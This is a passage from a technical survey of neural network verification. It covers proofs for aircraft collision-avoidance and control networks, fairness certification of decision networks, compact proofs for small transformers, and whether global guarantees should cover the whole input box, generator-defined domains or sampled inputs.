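In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing and the network advises a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact polynomial check, because the straight-line approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

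The two safe networks do not make the whole system safe, because each new advisory switches control to another network, which may be one of the six unsafe ones. Teuber and colleagues also found counterexamples for the two safe networks when the intruder climbs or descends. An engineer can still use the lists of unsafe regions to retrain the networks or to decide when to switch to a backup controller.

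The same tool checked cruise-control networks in 47 to 300 seconds. It also proved that a controller for steering an airship in random wind was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. The controller performed very well on average, and Teuber and colleagues discovered the problem only through verification.

Designers can also train a second network to supply the invariant instead of deriving it by hand. The safety certificates in the competition benchmark cersyve are such networks. The verifier has to prove that every state the certificate accepts meets the safety constraint, and that the controller moves the system from accepted states only to accepted states. The proofs for the six certificates that pass rely on a model of the system's motion that the benchmark's designers wrote into the network, so they apply to the real system only as far as that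 model is accurate.

### Decisions about people

Networks that assess loan applicants or criminal defendants usually receive a short list of attributes with known ranges. Dependency fairness means that the decision stays the same when only a protected attribute changes. This property is easy to state for all possible applicants.

Caterina Urban, Maria Christakis and colleagues built the verifier Libra to check neural networks for fairness and described it in 2020 in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. Libra divides the input space into parts until few neurons in each part are unstable, then works backwards from each possible decision to find the inputs that lead to it. If two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute can receive different decisions, Libra reports the region where this happens and its size.

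The running example illustrates such a result. Let x₂ be a protected attribute with the values −1, 0 and 1, let x₁ range from −1 to 1, and let outputs above 1 mean "high". For x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the output is x₁ + 1, so the decision is "high" when x₁ is above 0. For x₂ = 0, the output is 2·ReLU(x₁), so the decision is "high" only when x₁ is above 0.5. The decision therefore depends on x₂ only when x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier can certify 75% of the range as fair and report the other 25% as biased, which is much more informative for a developer than a single counterexample.

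Dividing the input space is easier for fairness than for robustness. When checking robustness, cutting the input box can separate two nearby inputs and hide a violation (see the section on methods without enumeration). A fairness check compares two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute. They have the same income, so a cut along income never separates them, and each part can be checked on its own processor.

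In *Fairify* (2023), Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan also divide the input space into small parts. Many neurons are always inactive within a given part, so their tool removes them and passes the smaller network to a general logic solver. For each part, the tool returns either a proof or a pair of applicants as a counterexample, unless it runs out of time. They tested it on 25 networks from four sources, making this one of the broader studies of networks that developers had trained for other purposes.

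The softmax-based verifier from 2024 added a confidence threshold to such checks. None of these tools detects when a network uses a correlated attribute, such as a postcode, as a substitute for ethnicity.

### Transformers

Softmax attention does not divide the input space into polytopes, so most of the methods in the earlier sections do not apply directly to transformers. But a text transformer's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many possible inputs of a given length. In principle, a computer can run the model on all of them.

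In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers with one attention layer to output the largest of k numbers. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers and k = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. These are few enough to test one by one, so the result of a shorter proof can be compared with the model's true accuracy.

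A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the model works. These models pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Suppose the attention score of the largest number exceeds the score of every other number by at least g. Softmax then gives the largest number a weight of at least

1/(1 + (k − 1)·e^(−g))

For k = 4 and g = 5, this is 98%. The other three numbers, whatever they are, share at most 2% of the weight. If the correct answer's lead in output score is larger than any change this 2% can cause, a single calculation shows that the model is right on every sequence of this kind, without running each one.

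The argument fails when two numbers have similar attention scores. Counting only the sequences on which it works gives a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs, but does not guarantee a correct answer on the other sequences.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was small variations in the weights that follow no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each of them, and these add up.

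Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as testing all inputs and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Unlike the max-of-k models, these networks contain ReLU layers, but they are not transformers.

These results are very far from applying to current language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens and 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of a thousand. Current models process much longer texts and have many layers through which worst-case errors can build up. There is also no known formula for the correct reply to every prompt, as there is for the correct answer to every input in the max-of-k task.

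Even local proofs are difficult for much smaller transformers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries about small image transformers. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks.

### What the successful cases have in common

In most of these cases, the network has few inputs. Three inputs vary in the vertical collision-avoidance check, each ACAS Xu network has five, and the smallest transformers discussed here with published whole-domain proofs take four tokens. TwoSafe's proof for an activity classifier with 561 inputs is an exception, but it concerns only very small input changes.

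The researchers also had a standard of correct behaviour that was independent of the network and of labelled examples. It came from physics for aircraft and cars, from a list of protected attributes for decisions about people, and from arithmetic for the max-of-k models. Classifiers of photographs lack such a standard.

A verifier can finish checking a small network against a clear standard, but the network may still fail. ACAS Xu violates the only one of its properties that covers the whole domain, and six of the eight vertical networks are unsafe. Half of the cersyve certificates also fail, although that benchmark deliberately includes certificates that had not yet had their final training. Designers who want a proof over the whole range should therefore expect to retrain the network several times, using the counterexamples from each failed attempt.

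## Which inputs should a global guarantee cover?

The input domain of a digit classifier is usually the box [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, which contains every possible greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Almost none of these images look like a digit or any other recognizable object, but many verifiers cover the whole box anyway. The alternatives are to restrict the proof to inputs that a model of the data can produce, or to estimate, without a proof, how often the network fails on realistic inputs.

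### The case against the whole box

Pictures of handwritten digits are mostly black, but images in which at least half of the pixels are darker than 10% of full brightness make up less than one part in 10¹⁷⁰ of the box's volume. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, object that a proof attempt over such a box often fails on meaningless inputs. They trained a classifier on digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels and searched for images that it labels "7" or "8" with low confidence. The verifier returned noise, and a developer can learn very little from it about how the classifier will handle real digits.

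Noise can also make a correct result useless. VHAGaR's bound depends on every input in the box, so a single noise image can raise it above the margin of every real image. This may be why its typical bound in the digit experiment described earlier protected none of the images in the dataset. A designer who retrains the network until the property also holds on noise may lose accuracy on real images for no benefit.

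### Reasons to cover it anyway

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen reply that the box contains all the meaningful inputs, so a proof over the box covers them without anyone having to define them. Including other inputs can make a proof fail or take longer, but it can't make a false guarantee look true.

Unusual inputs do occur. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* notes that an adversary does not have to stay close to a known image, and a broken sensor can produce images that no designer thought of. The value of covering such inputs depends on the property being proved. A proof that limits a controller's steering angle on every input still holds when the camera fails. A robustness proof is less useful here because it shows only that similar noise images get the same label, which could be a wrong one such as "authorised user".

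A confidence threshold exempts the noise that the network is unsure about. Unfortunately, networks are often sure about noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that this is almost always the case far enough from the data. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually stays in one linear region. The scores are affine there, so the lead of the top score usually keeps growing with distance. In the running example, the softmax confidence never exceeds 73% inside the box, but at (5, 0), outside it, the confidence is 99.99%. (In the opposite direction f stays at 0, so the confidence stays at 73%.)

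A bounded domain limits this growth (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021), but the limit can be too high to help. Abu Zaid and colleagues found noise images inside their box that the classifier labelled as digits with high confidence. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem for images by training networks to give low confidence far from the data, with little effect on ordinary test error. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that dominates the others far from the data. Both methods make a confidence threshold more useful, but neither guarantees that every noise image in a given box falls below it.

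### Describing the meaningful inputs

When inputs are physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, engineers can exclude impossible ones with linear preconditions. Suppose x₁ in the running example is a measurement that cannot fall below −0.5. The precondition x₁ ≥ −0.5 then removes the region where the added neuron 100·ReLU(−x₁ − 0.5) is active, and the Lipschitz constant drops from 100 to 2. Engineers have to know these ranges in advance, however, and *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) warns that this is difficult when another network produces the inputs.

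In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) define the domain as the output of a generative model, because no short list of inequalities separates images of digits from noise. Each generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, into an image. For each digit c, they train a generator G_c on images of that digit and connect its output to the input of the classifier C. The combined network C(G_c(z)) takes a latent vector and returns a label, which should be c. If both parts are ReLU networks, so is the combination, and the methods of the earlier sections apply to it.

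Fijalkow and Gupta define two properties of the combined network:

- **Global correctness:** for a random z, the label is c with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Global robustness:** with probability at least 1 − δ over z, the label is c for every z′ within ε of z.

The change of size ε applies to the latent vector z, not to the pixels. A small change in z usually produces a similar-looking digit, but some pixels may change by more than ε.

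Eight classifiers each labelled more than 99% of the ordinary test images correctly. On images sampled from generators trained on the original digits, their accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.6%. On images sampled from generators also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, it was between 92.8% and 97.7%. The generators may have caused some of these errors. When five people looked at 100 generated digits, they correctly identified 96, and the other four were unrecognisable or looked like a different digit.

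Robustness was too slow to measure because a good estimate needs tens of thousands of local checks, and each took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for pairs of nearby latent vectors whose images get different labels, and found some in less than a minute, even for a classifier trained to resist attacks.

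### How far the guarantee depends on the generator

Two generators trained on separate sets of digits gave nearly the same results, so the random choice of training images seems to matter little. But the kind of images matters a lot, since one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 93.8% when the generator's training set included the altered digits. A guarantee based on a generator trained without them would not have revealed this weakness.

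If the latent vector has fewer entries than the image has pixels, the generated images have no volume in the box. A real photograph will almost never equal one of them exactly, so a proof about generated images doesn't strictly cover it. A verifier can allow a small change to every pixel of the generated image, but for a digit image this adds 784 inputs to the problem, one per pixel.

Generators are still useful when they take a physical quantity as input, because the correct answer is then known. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned decoder to turn such quantities into images and checks whether a second network recovers them. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the idea to an aircraft on a runway. The generator turns the aircraft's state and a few latent variables into a camera image, which the controller uses to steer. The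 paper proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, provided the camera produces only images that the generator can produce.

Ladner and colleagues describe a related benchmark from the 2026 verification competition. Its generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier has to prove that the distance estimated from the image is close to the given one. Each query covers only small ranges of the distance and the four latent variables.

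Abu Zaid and colleagues wanted to control how unusual the covered images may be. Their generator is a flow, a network that can run backwards, so every image corresponds to exactly one latent vector. One type of layer maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, z₂ + m(z₁)), which can be reversed by subtracting m(z₁), whatever the function m is. These layers preserve volume, so the most probable latent vectors become the most probable images. With a suitable latent distribution, the most probable vectors are those whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most some number r, which linear inequalities can express.

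Restricting the search to the most typical 1% of images produced counterexamples that looked like real sevens and eights. But a proof over that set would leave out the other 99% of the images the flow generates. The running-time tests covered only parts of the set. The verifier ERAN finished within seconds, while Marabou reached its 200-second limit as those parts grew.

### Sampling inputs instead of proving a property

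The statistical alternative is to draw random inputs, check each one locally and bound the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that 10,000 independent samples all pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.03%, that is about 5%, so if none fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For n samples without a failure, the 95% limit is about 3/n, regardless of the size of the input domain or the network.

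The result applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. If we draw them uniformly from [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, we learn how the classifier behaves on noise. Goldman and Tsotsos argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) that most image datasets are not random samples of the images a system will be used on, because people choose the classes and then collect whatever pictures are convenient. An error bound computed from such a dataset may be wrong however many images it contains.

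Strict safety targets require many samples, even if the samples are perfect. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an industrial standard whose highest level permits one failure in 10,000 uses for parts that operate only occasionally. Showing that a part meets this level takes about 30,000 samples without a failure, and showing a failure rate of one in 100 million would take 300 million.

Statistical methods also differ in what they check around each sample. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw both inputs at random. Their property requires that

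P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

where x and x′ come from the input distribution. They intend it for settings without an attacker. Their proposed algorithm uses a relaxation to find polytopes that contain every violating pair, then samples inside these polytopes to estimate how likely a violation is. The paper reports no experiments.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates robustness separately for each class. For 100 images per class, the tool applies random changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, estimates how often the class's score changes by less than 0.07, and averages the results. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 800,000 parameters, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and each class took less than 21 minutes. The statistical guarantee allows an error of five percentage points, far more than the differences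 between classes, so it does not establish which class is most robust. The aeroplane images also showed only one aircraft type, the Airbus A320.

Random changes are much weaker than an attacker's. If a score is the sum of 784 pixels and an attacker raises every pixel by 0.04, the score rises by 784 · 0.04 = 31.4. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −0.04 and 0.04, most changes cancel, and the score's change has a standard deviation of only 0.65. The attacker's change is 48 times that standard deviation, so random sampling will practically never find it.

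Newer methods try to make the random changes to inputs more informative. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* repeatedly keeps the changes that come closest to altering the label and generates new ones from them, which helps estimate very small failure rates. It draws the original inputs from a probabilistic program that an expert writes to describe how members of a class arise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns the distribution of changes from data instead of assuming one.

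### Random images with worst-case changes

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, sample images at random but look for the worst change to each. For each sample, they record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They draw enough samples that, with high probability, the following holds for all confidence thresholds and radii at once: if no sample both reaches the threshold and changes label within the radius, fewer than 0.01% of all inputs do. If, in addition, at least 1% of all inputs reach the threshold, then fewer than 1% of those inputs change label within the radius (0.01%/1% = 1%).

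This takes 989,534 samples for an overall confidence of 99%. About 53,000 would be enough for one threshold and one radius chosen in advance, but with the larger sample an operator can look up a radius for each new input from the network's confidence on that input.

Blohm and colleagues tested networks with up to 9.5 million parameters. In 211 of 230 trials, the guarantees agreed with the results on test images. But for all the CIFAR-10 networks, they used an adversarial attack as the local check. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The CIFAR-10 guarantees therefore bound how often that particular attack succeeds. For digit classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues also used a sound verifier, with 31,635 samples and a weaker bound of 5%.

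### What an adversary or a shift in the data can do

The guarantees differ in how much they leave to an attacker and in what happens when the data change.

| Guarantee | Who may choose the input? | Who may choose the change? | If the data shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over the whole box | attacker | attacker | still holds |
| Proof over a modelled domain | attacker, within the model | attacker, within the model | does not cover inputs outside the model |
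| Sampling with a sound local verifier (Blohm and colleagues) | chance | attacker | the limit on failures rises |
| Sampling with random changes (Levy and colleagues) | chance | chance | the estimate may no longer apply |

A statistical bound does not protect against an attacker who can choose the image. A failure rate of 0.03% allows three failures in every 10,000 inputs, and the attacker needs to find only one to submit repeatedly. A proof over a modelled domain covers only images that the model produces, so the attacker can submit a different one. A flow is a partial defence because it can compute how typical each new image is, which lets the operator reject images outside the verified set. With a proof over the box, the attacker can use only changes larger than ε, inputs exempted by the confidence threshold, and inputs that the network already gets wrong.

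A shift in the data does not affect the truth of a proof over the box, although more of the new inputs may fall below the confidence threshold. For sampling, the damage depends on the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If Λ is 1%, a failure rate of 0.03% can rise to 1.03%. Blohm and colleagues prove that their limit of 0.01%/1% becomes

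(0.01% + Λ)/(1% − Λ)

With Λ = 0.1%, the limit rises from 1% to 12%. With Λ = 0.5%, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

Sampling is therefore most useful when the source of data is stable and nobody is trying to cause a failure. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, they can serve as a random sample for that hospital, but another hospital would have to collect its own.
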